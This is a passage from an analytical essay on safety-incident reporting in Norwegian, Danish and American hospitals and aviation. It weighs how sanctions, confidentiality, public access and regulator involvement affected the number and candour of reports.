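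The severity figures make that harder to believe. Reports of serious injury hardly changed and reports of deaths fell, so nearly all the increase was in reports of events that did little or no harm. Lippestad and colleagues suggest that hospitals may already have been reporting almost all of their most serious events to the supervisor, or may have been hiding many of them and continued to. The evaluators could not tell which was right, and thought that deaths might have become rarer.

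These figures probably understate the change, because the severity counts for 2013 cover only 7,145 of the 9,531 reports. If the remaining reports had the same mix, the true totals would be about 1,010 serious injuries and 420 deaths, a 40% rise in serious injuries and almost no change in deaths. If the centre classified the gravest reports first, the totals would be closer to those in the table. Under either assumption, the effect on reports of serious injury and death was far smaller than fourfold.

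Saastad and colleagues had noticed the shift towards milder events early. Of the first 1,592 reports the centre classified, 12% involved serious injury or death, compared with 33% under the supervisor. The 33% figure seems to leave out deaths. In the SINTEF data, serious injuries and deaths together made up 54% of reports in 2011, so the shift was larger than the centre's staff thought.

A chilling effect would produce this pattern, since near misses are the easiest events to keep quiet about. But long forms would also produce it, because few people will fill one in about something that turned out well.

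### What else changed in July 2012

Separation from sanctions was only one of the main differences Kunnskapssenteret listed between the two schemes. The new scheme also required hospitals to report electronically within 24 hours, whereas they had previously sent paper reports within two months.

The old deadline had given managers time to filter reports. At one hospital trust that Lippestad and colleagues visited, a report used to pass through the immediate manager, the clinic and the trust's leadership before it left the trust. Under the new scheme, staff at some trusts only had to tick a box in the internal log to send a copy to the centre. In a 2013 survey that the evaluators cite, 9 of 26 respondents said reports went directly from the writer to the centre, 15 said a quality department looked at them first, and 2 said the writer's manager did.

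Some of the increase may therefore be reports that staff had always written but managers used to hold back. One interviewee thought that many of the new reports did not meet the legal criteria and that hospitals would previously have screened them out. Such reports would raise the count even if nobody had become more candid.

The regional figures also suggest that the supervisor's loss of its role explains only part of the rise in reports. Between 2011 and 2013, reports rose 12-fold in western Norway, from 193 to 2,383, but only 3.1-fold in the north, from 215 to 667. The supervisor lost its role everywhere on the same day. If that had the same proportional effect in every region, it cannot have multiplied reports by much more than 3.1, unless something else held down reporting in the north. The 3.1-fold rise also includes any effect of the electronic forms and the shorter deadline. Lippestad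 and colleagues attribute the regional differences to how well local reporting systems worked before and after the change.

Reporting also rose very quickly, with the centre receiving about 700 reports a month from the start, compared with roughly 180 for the supervisor. An easier form can have its full effect on the first day, but a promise of immunity can influence only people who have heard of it, and some interviewees said that staff often knew little about the scheme.

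The new scheme also allowed anonymous reporting, but this probably mattered little. Hospitals removed names before sending reports to the centre. Inside the hospital, staff usually had to log in to write a report, and the evaluators came across nobody who had reported anonymously.

Lippestad and colleagues asked hospitals whether the break with the supervisor had made a difference. Most respondents thought that people had greatly exaggerated the fear of sanctions. An employee in one quality department recalled the authorities opening a case against a staff member once or twice in six years. The impression at another trust was that staff tended to see a reported event as a risk the supervisor should be watching, and seldom hoped to hide it. A minority disagreed. One quality coordinator called the change "a small paradigm shift" and remembered colleagues worrying about their licences and reputations.

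Like the survey of American hospital executives, this evidence comes mainly from managers and quality staff, so the majority view should carry somewhat less weight. One trust also said that doctors were more aware than other staff of possible reprisals, while nurses and other care staff filed most of the reports. Fear could therefore have stopped many doctors from reporting without changing the total number of reports much.

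The rise in alerts to the supervisor is harder to reconcile with widespread fear. Hospitals had to alert Helsetilsynet to deaths and serious injuries that were unexpected given the known risks, and this duty continued after 2012. Alerts nearly tripled between 2011 and 2013, although the supervisor kept all its powers. The duty was new and only became statutory in 2012, so growing awareness of it could explain the increase. Alerts were still low in 2013, when hospitals sent 399 but reported 1,073 serious injuries and deaths to the centre. Some of that gap is legitimate, since not every bad outcome is unexpected, but some may be due to hospitals avoiding the supervisor.

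Although hospitals filed more reports, several complained that the 24-hour deadline made the reports hasty and left out context needed to understand what had happened. The centre could ask for more information, and some hospitals sent an update after finishing their own review. If candour includes completeness, the deadline made these reports less candid.

The supervisor's absence also caused problems. County governors, who supervise health services locally, learned less about their hospitals. The centre was supposed to warn Helsetilsynet when reports pointed to a serious failure of the system, but it issued no such warnings in 2013, and the evaluators questioned whether its methods could have detected such a failure. Staff at one trust worried that managers short of money would choose easy remedies, whereas a supervisor might have sent the case back and demanded more.

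### Norway brings the supervisor back

The scheme ended for reasons that had little to do with candour. By 2018 it was receiving about 10,000 reports a year and costing about 9 million kroner. The ministry complained in its consultation paper that the scheme had published only six learning notes in 2016 and five in 2017, and that nobody had documented any effect on patient safety. It wanted to spend the money on a wider duty to alert the supervisor, covering municipal and private care as well as hospitals. The ministry conceded that freedom from sanctions might have increased reporting, and that hospitals' own logs might receive fewer reports after the repeal, an unintended effect that it said could weaken safety.

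Helsedirektoratet, the health directorate, which by then ran the scheme, objected that the country would lose its continuous overview of incidents. In the parliamentary committee's report, Stortinget's *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen om Endringar i spesialisthelsetenestelova m.m*, four parties accepted the ministry's case, while three feared that fewer people would report incidents and near misses once the only sanction-free scheme was gone. Parliament repealed the duty on 28 March 2019 with Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 50* (2019). According to Helsetilsynet, from July 2019 municipal services also had to alert the supervisor, and patients and relatives gained the right to do so.

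Later figures suggest how much health workers now have to fear. *External inspection approaches and involvement of stakeholders' views in inspection*, a study of Norwegian inspectors, reports that county governors registered 4,473 serious-incident cases in 2021 and passed 225 of them, about one in twenty, to the supervisor for possible action against individual professionals. Many of the 225 may have ended without a penalty, but a nurse deciding whether to report would hardly consider the risk negligible.

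The argument about sanctions came back when the government proposed merging Ukom, an independent commission that investigates serious incidents without assigning blame, into the supervisor. Fagforbundet, a trade union with members in the health services, accepted that the supervisor took action against individuals in only a few cases, but argued that staff might still hold back. The government dropped the merger and kept two separate tracks, as committee members noted in Stortinget. A new scheme took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Helsetilsynet's *Ny meldeordning for alvorlige hendelser i helse- og omsorgstjenesten* (2026). Ukom explains that providers must now send the county governor their own review of what happened, the possible causes and the remedies within three months of reporting a serious incident. Authorities with supervisory powers will therefore read hospitals' analyses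 of their own mistakes, which reveal more than a bare notice of an incident. If people write less frankly when a powerful outsider will read their work, the effect should appear in those reviews.

### Massachusetts keeps the reader and presses harder

A 1986 law made Massachusetts hospitals report serious events to two agencies. The public could obtain the reports sent to the Department of Public Health. A division of the Board of Registration in Medicine received a separate set, which it had to keep confidential and which lawyers could not obtain for lawsuits. Doctors distrusted this arrangement from the beginning because the board also licenses them and could end their careers.

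In August 2003 the division wrote to hospitals that they were failing to comply with the reporting law. *Holding Hospitals Accountable for Improved Patient Safety* (2008) analysed all 1,317 reports that the division received from the state's 94 acute-care hospitals in fiscal years 2003 to 2005. (The yearly counts add up to 1,319, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

| Fiscal year | Reports | Non-fatal | Fatal | Fatal, with a planned corrective action |
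|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 223 | 89 | 134 | 45 (34%) |
| 2004 | 544 | 245 | 299 | 114 (38%) |
| 2005 | 552 | 292 | 260 | 121 (47%) |

Reports rose by 144% in a year and stayed at the new level. Reports of non-fatal incidents more than tripled over the period, while reports of fatal ones roughly doubled. Hospitals that feared the board would presumably have kept withholding non-fatal incidents, which were easier to hide. The figures cover only major incidents, not near misses.

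The reports also became somewhat fuller. The share of fatal incidents for which the hospital set out a corrective action rose from 34% to 38%, which could be chance, and then to 47%, which probably was not. Among non-fatal incidents the share hardly moved, from 57% to 55%. The study attributes the delay to the division taking more than a year to respond to hospitals, which then adjusted their next reports to its expectations. Hospitals may have thought harder about prevention, learned what the division wanted to see in a report, or both.

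Hospitals started from an extremely low base of fewer than three reports each a year, and the study had no control group. It also had no counts from the public channel over the same three years, which would have been the obvious comparison. If public reports had stayed flat while confidential ones doubled, that would have suggested that publication was deterring reports. The study also could not show whether hospitals reserved their more sensitive events for the confidential channel.

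The letter was one of several changes, as board members also visited hospitals and the division began to treat reporting as a dialogue. Fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation, since hospitals that failed to report faced no significant consequences in practice, and about a third of them were still reporting nothing in 2005. It is more likely that many hospitals neglected their duty to report while nobody seemed to care about it, and took it up when somebody did. The study counted only what hospitals passed on, so it doesn't show whether nurses and doctors wrote more in the hospitals' own logs.

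### Firewalls, split channels and legal privilege

Other American states have tried to reassure hospitals by limiting who sees a report. Marchev, Rosenthal and Booth (2003), in *How States Report Medical Errors to the Public*, interviewed officials in 19 of the 21 states that had mandatory reporting. Five of the 21 gave reports no specific protection. Most of the others protected reports but let the reporting system share them with other state agencies. Utah and Maine kept reports from their own hospital regulators.

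Officials in every state interviewed complained of under-reporting, whatever protection the state offered. Marchev and colleagues concluded that it is hard to link protection to reporting. That is fair, but the interviews cannot show that protection is useless, because officials would complain whether hospitals reported 10% of events or 40%. Maine's system was not yet funded, and Utah's had been running for only about two years. Officials also gave reasons for under-reporting other than fear of liability and bad publicity. Hospitals had poor systems for spotting incidents, the definitions were unclear, hospitals found reporting burdensome and of little use, and states seldom enforced the duty to report.

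New York tried pressuring hospitals to report instead of protecting them when they did, with a report that named only the hospitals with the lowest reporting rates. This kind of publicity gives hospitals a reason to report more, rather than less as is usually feared, because it exposes those that report little without making reporting any riskier. It could also encourage hospitals to pad their counts with trivial events.

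Under Pennsylvania's 2002 law, hospitals report serious events to both the state health department, which licenses them, and a separate Patient Safety Authority, but report lesser incidents only to the authority. The people who classify events therefore have a motive to call a borderline injury an incident, so that the department does not receive the report. This would not change the total number of reports, and front-line staff might still report candidly. To detect such downgrading, reviewers would have to reclassify a sample of reports without knowing how the hospital had classified them.

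The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 offers broader protection. Hospitals can send safety information to private patient safety organisations for analysis, and the act generally keeps that material from courts, the public and regulators. It does not cover records that hospitals must keep or submit under other laws. Because the act excludes courts, the public and regulators at once, a rise in reporting among hospitals that use these organisations would not show which exclusion mattered. Hospitals also choose whether to take part, and those that do may already care more about safety.

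Denmark's Patient Safety Act of 2004 set up a national database to which staff must report incidents and near misses, and guaranteed that they would not be punished for reporting. *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* describes the system as one of the broadest in Europe, since staff can report virtually any event that may affect a patient's safety. Yet Danish researchers later estimated that staff reported only about 4% of incidents. An evaluation for the Danish government in 2006 found that 16% of doctors and 20% of nurses did not report because they doubted that the system could prevent anything. Protection from punishment was not enough to get most incidents reported, but without a count from before the law, nobody can tell how much it helped.

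Studies of reporting laws have mostly measured whether patients became safer, not whether staff became more candid. Milligan, Allin and colleagues (2021), in *Mandatory reporting legislation in Canada*, found ten eligible studies, all on infections that patients caught in care. Two found that infections fell significantly where reporting was mandatory, and the other eight found little or no effect or were inconclusive. If hospitals counted their own infections, even a fall in the recorded rate would be ambiguous, because less candid counting would also lower it.

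Milligan and colleagues also compared the reporting laws of the eight Canadian provinces and territories that have them. All eight restrict the use of reports in legal proceedings and seven provide for confidentiality, but only four protect the person who reports from retaliation. Legislators have apparently worried more about legal proceedings than about retaliation by employers, even though an employer can more easily make a nurse's life difficult.

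### How much is left for the reader to explain

In Massachusetts, reports rose by a factor of 2.4 in one year while the body reading them kept all its powers, which gives a rough idea of how much other changes can raise reporting. If Norway's electronic forms, weaker filtering by managers and publicity for the new scheme together had the same effect, a factor of about 1.8 of its 4.4-fold rise would be left for the change of reader and the immunity that came with it. This estimate borrows a number from another country and assumes that the effects multiply, so the true factor could easily be 1, meaning no effect, or 3. A 1.8-fold increase would still matter a great deal, especially if it were mainly in reports of near misses.

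Any such effect would come from the supervisor's power to punish, since the reports always had an outside reader. After July 2012 a state body continued to read them, and hospitals sent it far more reports than they had ever sent the supervisor. This is good evidence against the strong claim that hospital staff stop reporting whenever an outsider can read what they write. But the evidence applies to a reader who received no names, published only summaries and lessons, and could take no action against the writer. For a reader who can punish, the Norwegian and Massachusetts figures make a large effect on reports of the gravest events unlikely, but the effect on reports of near misses is still unknown.

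The 2019 repeal could provide a more direct test. Norwegian hospitals kept their internal logs, their electronic forms and the same duty to alert the supervisor, but lost an outside reader that had no power over them. If being read is enough to make people hold back, entries in the internal logs should have become more frequent or franker after the repeal. If staff had been writing partly because somebody outside took an interest, the number of entries should have fallen, as the three dissenting parties feared. The comparison would need care because hospitals had only just adopted a common system for classifying incidents, and the new investigation commission was starting work at about the same time.

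## Whether the reader's power to punish matters: American aviation since 1968

In Norway the reader changed and the threat of sanctions disappeared on the same day, which makes their effects hard to separate. They are easier to separate in American aviation. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA read pilots' reports of near collisions and promised not to punish anyone over them, and it kept reading after the promise expired. In 1976 it handed a broader reporting system to NASA, an aeronautics and space agency with no power over pilots. Since the 1990s FAA officials have also read reports that pilots send to their own airlines, under agreements that limit the penalties.

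### Immunity for near collisions, 1968 to 1971

Before 1968 many people did not report near collisions because they feared enforcement, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). The agency therefore offered immunity for one year from 1 January 1968, and later extended the offer to 31 December 1971. Once anyone had reported a near collision, the FAA would not penalise any of the people involved, even if the report or a later investigation showed that they had broken the rules. Reporters could also ask the FAA in writing to keep the report and the names from the public, as a 1958 statute allowed. However, the form asked for the reporter's name, address and pilot ratings, and it went directly to the FAA, which could suspend a pilot's licence.

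McKenzie and Shughart's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* gives an average of 1,620 near misses a year while immunity lasted, and a total of 231 in 1972. The table adds later figures from their article and from Moore's report for Congress.

| Year | Immunity | Near collisions reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–71 | For everyone involved | 1,620 a year on average |
| 1972 | None | 231 |
| 1983 | Only through a report to NASA | 475 (originally 286) |
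| 1984 | Only through a report to NASA | 589 (originally 299) |
| 1985 | Only through a report to NASA | 758 |
| 1986 | Only through a report to NASA | 840 |

Aircraft cannot have become 86% less likely to come close to each other in a single year. Even in 1986, when domestic airlines flew two and a half times as many passenger-miles as in 1972, the number of reported near misses was only about half the average when reporters had immunity.

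The counts are rough, though, because the FAA left many reports out of its database until 1985. If the 1972 figure missed the same share of reports as the original figures for 1983 and 1984, pilots filed between about 380 and 455 reports in 1972, and the fall would be 72% to 76%. The immunity programme also invited a report from one crew member of each aircraft, so its totals may count some encounters twice. McKenzie and Shughart give no separate figures for the four years, and an average would hide a decline that began before immunity ended. They also give no count from before 1968, so there is no way to check whether the offer of immunity raised reporting.

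When the programme ended, the FAA also stopped campaigning for reports, or at least had less reason to campaign. Its officials told McKenzie and Shughart that the number of reports depends heavily on attention from the press and Congress. In Massachusetts, a regulator raised the number of reports from hospitals by a factor of 2.4, mainly by pressing for them. If the end of the FAA's campaign reduced reports by the same factor, the loss of immunity would account for a fall by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, after correcting for missing reports.

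Later accounts of the programme conflict. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the FAA revoked immunity after about a year and that too few reports then came in to be useful, but the FAA's own circular shows that immunity lasted four years. Finlayson and Ims (1983), in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, describe pilots' response as apathetic even under immunity, because pilots did not trust it. Apathy is hard to reconcile with 1,620 reports a year, unless there were far more near collisions than that.

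Despite these problems, the episode has an important advantage over the hospital cases. The FAA read the reports throughout, so the 1972 fall in reporting cannot be due to a new reader gaining access.

### NASA takes over the reading

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. They reported it to United's internal programme, which warned other United pilots. Finlayson and Ims add that United notified the FAA, but the warning did not reach TWA.

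The FAA responded in April 1975 with its own programme, which offered limited immunity and anonymity to people who reported hazards. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the programme had received no reports after six months. Eisenbraun also describes a failure but implies that it received at least a few, since he says that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over.

A similar promise from the same agency had apparently brought in well over a thousand reports a year before 1972. One difference this time was that pilots' groups had come to distrust the FAA. Eisenbraun explains that they believed it had manipulated or left out data from the earlier near-collision study. The agency had also let immunity lapse before. Most aviation organisations opposed the new programme, and the Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not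 be the one to receive the reports. The lack of reports therefore reflects an organised refusal as well as individual pilots' fears.

The FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports. The organisations agreed to recommend the new Aviation Safety Reporting System after winning changes, including the removal of airlines' names from the database. The system opened on 15 April 1976 and handled each report as follows.

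1. The reporter filled in a form and posted it to NASA. A detachable strip held the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers.
2. A pilot or a lawyer with aviation experience checked the report for evidence of a crime or an accident. NASA sent such reports, with the name still attached, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators, and a copy to the FAA. It did not look for ordinary breaches of the flying rules, and did not tell the FAA about any that it noticed.
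3. During the same check, NASA picked out urgent hazards for priority treatment.
4. An analyst, in many cases a retired pilot, telephoned the reporter if the account was unclear or if more detail would help. About 16% of reports needed such a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.
5. NASA returned the strip to the reporter as a receipt and kept no copy. The analyst also blotted out anything else in the report that could identify people. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours.
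6. The analyst coded the report for a computer database, which also stored the anonymised narrative word for word. NASA destroyed the paper original 45 days later.

As with the confidential scheme on Britain's railways, nobody could betray the reporter once these steps were complete.

The designers of NASA's reporting system expected about 2,000 reports a year, but it received more than 5,000. It received 1,464 in its first quarter, according to the summary *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. About 70% of reports contained information about human error. NASA's James Kramer told Congress that people often disclosed mistakes to the system that they would not mention to anyone else.

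One report shows what the FAA could gain from this. Controllers told a pilot flying near Las Vegas at night to descend to 3,500 feet at his discretion, then gave him a heading. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before they told him it was 4,800 feet. The report was the second of its kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

The contrast between 1975 and 1976 suggests that people respond to who reads a report even when the regulator has already promised immunity. But the unions' endorsement came at the same time as the new reader. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, also insisted on making the immunity "really strong", according to AOPA. So the tenfold rise reflects the combined effect of a reader with no power to punish, a stronger promise of immunity by the FAA, and the endorsement of unions that pilots trusted.

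### The 1979 dispute over immunity

Under the original terms, a report to NASA protected everyone involved in the incident, not just the person who wrote it. The FAA had 45 days after an incident to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it. If someone had reported it in time, the FAA waived disciplinary action. The waiver did not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct if it had evidence from another source.

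In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed to abolish the waiver. NASA would still hide reporters' identities from the FAA. But if the FAA learned of a violation from a controller or another crew, the pilot could no longer avoid a penalty by having filed a report.

Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had prevented another 116, about a quarter of the combined total. Enforcement actions against airlines and their staff had fallen by 22% while traffic grew. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation, a clear case of defensive reporting. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems NASA passed on, and that it had more recent information, which it could check because it knew the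 sources.

His critics replied with other figures. NASA's managers found that only 175 of about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 matched a report on file. In 21 of those cases the waiver did not apply, for example because the act was deliberate, and the FAA could have pursued enforcement. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, calculated that about 28% of the blocked enforcement actions had failed because the FAA did not query NASA within 45 days. In another 40%, the FAA's own inspectors had noted deficiencies in the agency's equipment or procedures.

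Both sides' figures can be right. Bond counted cases against airline pilots that would otherwise have led to enforcement, whereas NASA's managers counted all queries, many of which would presumably have come to nothing. Immunity could therefore block a quarter of the serious cases in one group and still account for only 5% of queries overall. If Burton's 28% applies to Bond's 116 cases, immunity itself stopped about 84 of them, or roughly a fifth of the actions the FAA could have taken against airline pilots. That is a real loss for enforcement, but Bond did not show that the lost penalties would have made flying safer, and his answers about how much information the FAA would lose did not satisfy Burton's subcommittee.

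In the simple model of a person deciding whether to report, a report creates no penalty of its own when NASA hides the name. Without the waiver, pilots face the same expected penalty from being caught through another source, *fQ*, whether or not they report, so they report if the benefit *b* exceeds the effort *c*. With the waiver, filing removes that expected penalty, which adds *fQ* to the value of reporting. If *f* is 0.2 and *Q* is 10, it adds 2, which is twice the effort in the earlier example.

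The extra reward is largest for violations that others can easily see and close to zero for mistakes that nobody else noticed. Under Bond's plan, NASA should therefore have lost mainly reports of events that the FAA could learn about elsewhere, and few reports of the unnoticed near misses that made the system valuable. That would support Bond, provided that pilots understood the plan.

John O'Donnell, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said that nobody would provide detailed information and then let the FAA use it to build a case, although the plan would not have given the FAA any reports. Burton had warned Bond that the average pilot, already suspicious of the FAA, might confuse losing immunity with losing anonymity. Such a misunderstanding could deter people from reporting as much as a real threat would.

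Bond compromised. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) set out new terms from 1 July of that year. The FAA would investigate violations fully and could record a finding against a pilot, but would not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions held:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation since the first reporting programme began in 1975;
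- the person could prove that they had sent NASA a report within 10 days.

A report no longer protected anyone except the person who filed it. A separate regulation barred the FAA from using reports filed with NASA in disciplinary cases, except for information about crimes and accidents.

### What happened to reports after July 1979

Reporting did not collapse. NASA had received just over 17,000 reports by June 1979, or about 5,400 a year. In a study completed in January 1983, Finlayson and Ims put the total at more than 32,000. Depending on when in 1982 NASA reached that number, it received about 4,200 to 5,400 reports a year under the narrower immunity. The rate may thus have stayed level or fallen by about a fifth, whereas near-collision reports had fallen by at least 70% in 1972.

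The difference makes sense if pilots cared mainly about what could happen to them. In 1972 they lost all immunity and still had to give their names to the FAA, whereas in 1979 they kept most of their immunity and all of their confidentiality.

However, the total could hide a fall in the number of incidents reported, because each pilot now needed a personal receipt, which gave two pilots in one cockpit reason to file separately about the same incident. Eisenbraun predicted that this would keep the number of reports up but change their character. The narrower terms did not obviously fill the system with trivial reports. NASA's advisory committee judged 97% of reports relevant to safety in its 1979 evaluation, and 97.7% of a sample of 353 in 1982. But a relevant report isn't necessarily frank, and nobody seems to have compared the frankness of narratives from before and after the change.

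Air traffic controllers may be an exception to the general stability. They had sent 44.5% of the reports in an early analysis, or about 2,400 a year at the average rate. A NASA bulletin (1996) lists only 83 reports from controllers out of 2,568 in March 1996. Pilots sent 2,452 that month, nearly as many as they had sent in a whole year before the 1979 change. The new waiver did not cover controllers, whom the FAA dealt with under internal directives. The FAA also employed them, so it could discipline them even without taking away a licence.

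The directives may not have been the only cause. The government dismissed most controllers after the 1981 strike, and a single month is weak evidence. But controllers certainly left many errors out of their reports to the FAA. *Incident Data and Aviation Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1989) describes how computers at the centres for high-altitude traffic began recording every loss of the required distance between aircraft, under a program controllers called the "snitch patch". Recorded errors at those centres rose from 429 in 1983 to 1,497 in 1984. Around airports, where controllers still filed the reports themselves, recorded errors rose only from 292 to 388.

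If the true number of errors at the centres was the same in both years, people had reported fewer than three in ten. Much of the gap was probably not concealment, since 85% of the errors at the centres in 1985, the first year with severity ratings, were minor, and controllers had difficulty telling a distance slightly under five miles from one slightly over. Besides showing the FAA more errors, automatic detection led controllers to space aircraft much further apart.

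NASA's system later received many more reports, with 107,879 in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights (NASA, 2021). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives 106,087 for 2023. These figures cannot show how pilots responded to the 1979 terms, because the totals in NASA (2021) include reports that airlines forward from their own programmes. The terms have hardly changed, except that a past violation now disqualifies a pilot for only five years.

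NASA's method also depends on there being many people who could have filed any given report. Finlayson and Ims recommended a similar system for nuclear power, but noted that the United States had only 75 operating reactors, where the same operators worked in the same place every day. Removing a name would protect such an operator much less than it protects a pilot, whose flight is one of tens of thousands each day. They also noted that the nuclear regulator usually punished the company and rarely the individual, so operators had less to fear from it than pilots did from the FAA.

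### An FAA official on the committee

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, the regulator once again reads reports. An airline, its employees' union and the FAA sign an agreement under which employees report incidents and mistakes to the airline. A committee with one representative from each of the three reads every report and decides by consensus whether to accept it. It rejects reports of crimes, intentional disregard for safety, drug or alcohol use and deliberate falsification. For other reports, it looks for causes and may recommend a remedy, such as retraining, which the employee must complete to keep the programme's protection. When the programmes spread in the 2000s, this protection meant that the FAA took no action over an accepted report if it was the only source of evidence. If other evidence existed, the FAA went no further than a warning or a letter of correction.

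This is a demanding test of regulator access because the FAA representative usually comes from the office that supervises the airline and hears about pilots' mistakes soon after they happen. The representative has every power that the FAA had in 1975, but the agreement on penalties limits the danger to pilots.

In 2003 the FAA brought the programme under the 1996 statute on voluntarily supplied information, which keeps these reports from the public. A 2012 statute also exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act. Neither statute stops an airline from disciplining its own pilot. Pilots' protection from discipline depends on the agreement, which the parties have to renew.

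The programme stopped at Delta in 2006 and at American, Comair and US Airways in 2008, when the pilots' agreements lapsed. The dispute was mainly over when an airline could discipline a pilot who had reported. The FAA's presence on the committee was not the main objection at these airlines, and the FAA had the same seat at airlines where the programme continued.

These lapses are good evidence that a regulator can have access without stopping people from taking part, if it gives up most of its penalties. They also support EUROCONTROL's suggestion that staff may have more to fear from an employer than from a safety regulator. Together with the fall in 1972, they make it unlikely that pilots object simply to the FAA reading their reports.

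The agreements are weaker evidence about candour. A union's signature shows that it considers the bargain worthwhile for its members, but a pilot can join the programme and still write a guarded account. NASA's *ASRS*, a history of its own system from about 2002, warns that people who report to airline-run programmes may not be completely forthcoming about their own mistakes or those of colleagues. It attributes this to worries about legal and financial liability inside the company rather than to the FAA's presence. NASA has an interest in recommending an independent receiver, and it gives no figures. Its database could provide them, because it contains both reports that pilots sent directly to NASA and reports that airlines forwarded. Reviewers who did not know the source of each report could record whether the writer admitted an error, and the two groups could then be compared on similar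 events.

Limited penalties can also attract people who mainly want protection. In 2009 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that unclear FAA guidance had allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse of the programme, and wanted the FAA to make clear that it was not an amnesty. Bond had made a similar complaint thirty years earlier. The same audit criticised the FAA for failing to analyse the reports nationally, without which its officials could read each report in committee and still miss patterns across airlines.

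Airlines still ran such programmes in 2025, and smaller operators had joined them. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers 292 participating members, which sent 1,072 reports in the first half of the year. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation attributes the fall to the season, better compliance and training, but acknowledges that people may have become less willing to take part. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* gives 2,079 reports for the whole year, fewer than in 2024. That leaves 1,007 for the second half, or about 168 a month, so the decline did not continue. In the overview, the foundation also says it will watch for "Reporting Fatigue", which could reduce reporting for reasons unrelated to punishment.

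NASA's system shows no similar decline. The foundation reports that the system received an average of 11,000 reports a month in the first part of 2025, so people evidently still report in large numbers under rules that combine confidentiality with limited immunity. The system was still running in 2026, when its monthly newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), reached its 555th edition.

It is less certain whether the FAA makes good use of the reports it receives. In January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025) reports that the FAA already had data on dozens of incidents that experts considered a safety concern, but had not acted on them. Lawmakers, who apparently did not know about the data, had approved 10 more daily flights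 at the airport the year before. Pilots who conclude from this that reporting achieves nothing have less reason to report, even if they are safe from punishment.

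## Whether publication does the damage: Danish aviation before and after 2001

In the American cases, penalties for pilots changed more than the public's access to their reports. Denmark is a better test of the effect of publication. Its aviation regulator, Statens Luftfartsvæsen, received pilots' reports both before and after the law changed in 2001. In 1997 it had to release some of them to the press. The 2001 law made such a release a criminal offence and gave people who reported their own mistakes immunity from prosecution.

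### The release of 1997

In autumn 1997 journalists used Denmark's freedom of information law to obtain reports from one Danish airline, and the airlines protested. The regulator then noticed that pilots at Danish airlines were sending it far fewer reports. The figures are in the explanatory notes to the bill behind the 2001 law, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2000).

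| Year | Reports from pilots | Change from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 356 | – |
| 1997 | 205 | −42% |
| 1998 | 179 | −50% |
| 1999 | 139 | −61% |

The regulator blamed the fall entirely on fear that reports would become public. It did not believe that safety problems had become so much rarer. Its own access to reports had not changed, and pilots had no immunity before or after the release, so publication was apparently the only difference.

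*Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors, places the forced release before the halving of reports. But the decline seems to have begun before the release. In 1996 pilots filed about 30 reports a month. At that rate they would have filed 237 by the end of August 1997, more than they filed in the whole year. If they filed 15 a month from October, the same rate as in 1998, they would have filed about 160 in the first nine months. That is 18 a month, already 40% below the 1996 rate. Compared with that lower rate, reports were down by only 16% in 1998 and by 35% in 1999.

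This calculation assumes that reports arrive evenly over the year. Pilots may have heard about the journalists' request before the regulator complied with it. 1996 may also have been an unusual year, and the notes give no earlier figures to compare it with. The release probably reduced reporting, but by less than half.

It is also unclear who held the reports back. Much of the reporting was voluntary, so pilots could stop without breaking any rule. But airlines collected similar reports for their own quality systems, and the protests came from the airlines. If they stopped passing copies on, pilots may have been writing as frankly as before in logs that the regulator no longer saw. In the first parliamentary debate on the bill, Klaus Kjær of the Danish People's Party claimed, without giving figures, that people had been reluctant to report bird strikes for fear of harming the sale of Copenhagen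 Airport (Folketinget, 2001). Removing pilots' names from published reports would not address that kind of commercial fear.

The release also deprived the regulator of information from another official body. Christensen notes that Denmark's accident investigators stopped sending it supplementary information. The investigators had to keep secret what pilots and airlines told them, but that rule no longer applied once the information reached the regulator, which had to consider releasing any document that someone requested. The investigators had no punishment to fear, so they presumably stopped because the regulator could no longer promise to protect their sources. Public access can therefore reduce the information a regulator receives, even when the people who wrote the original reports haven't changed their behaviour.

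### The 2001 law

Air traffic controllers created the political pressure for change. In 2000 the chair of their association said on national television that fear of punishment and exposure kept controllers from reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together. The authorities had prosecuted controllers over such events. The interviewer had learned that Sweden recorded many more safety events than Denmark, with about the same amount of civilian traffic.

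Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, passed the *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2001) on 3 May 2001, and reporting under the new rules began on 15 August.

- Pilots, controllers, mechanics, airports and others must report listed events that affected safety, or could have, without causing an accident or a concrete danger of one. Anyone who fails to report risks a fine or up to four months in prison.
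- People who report an event within 72 hours have immunity from prosecution under aviation law for their part in it.
- Immunity does not extend to accidents, or to basic offences such as flying drunk or without a licence.
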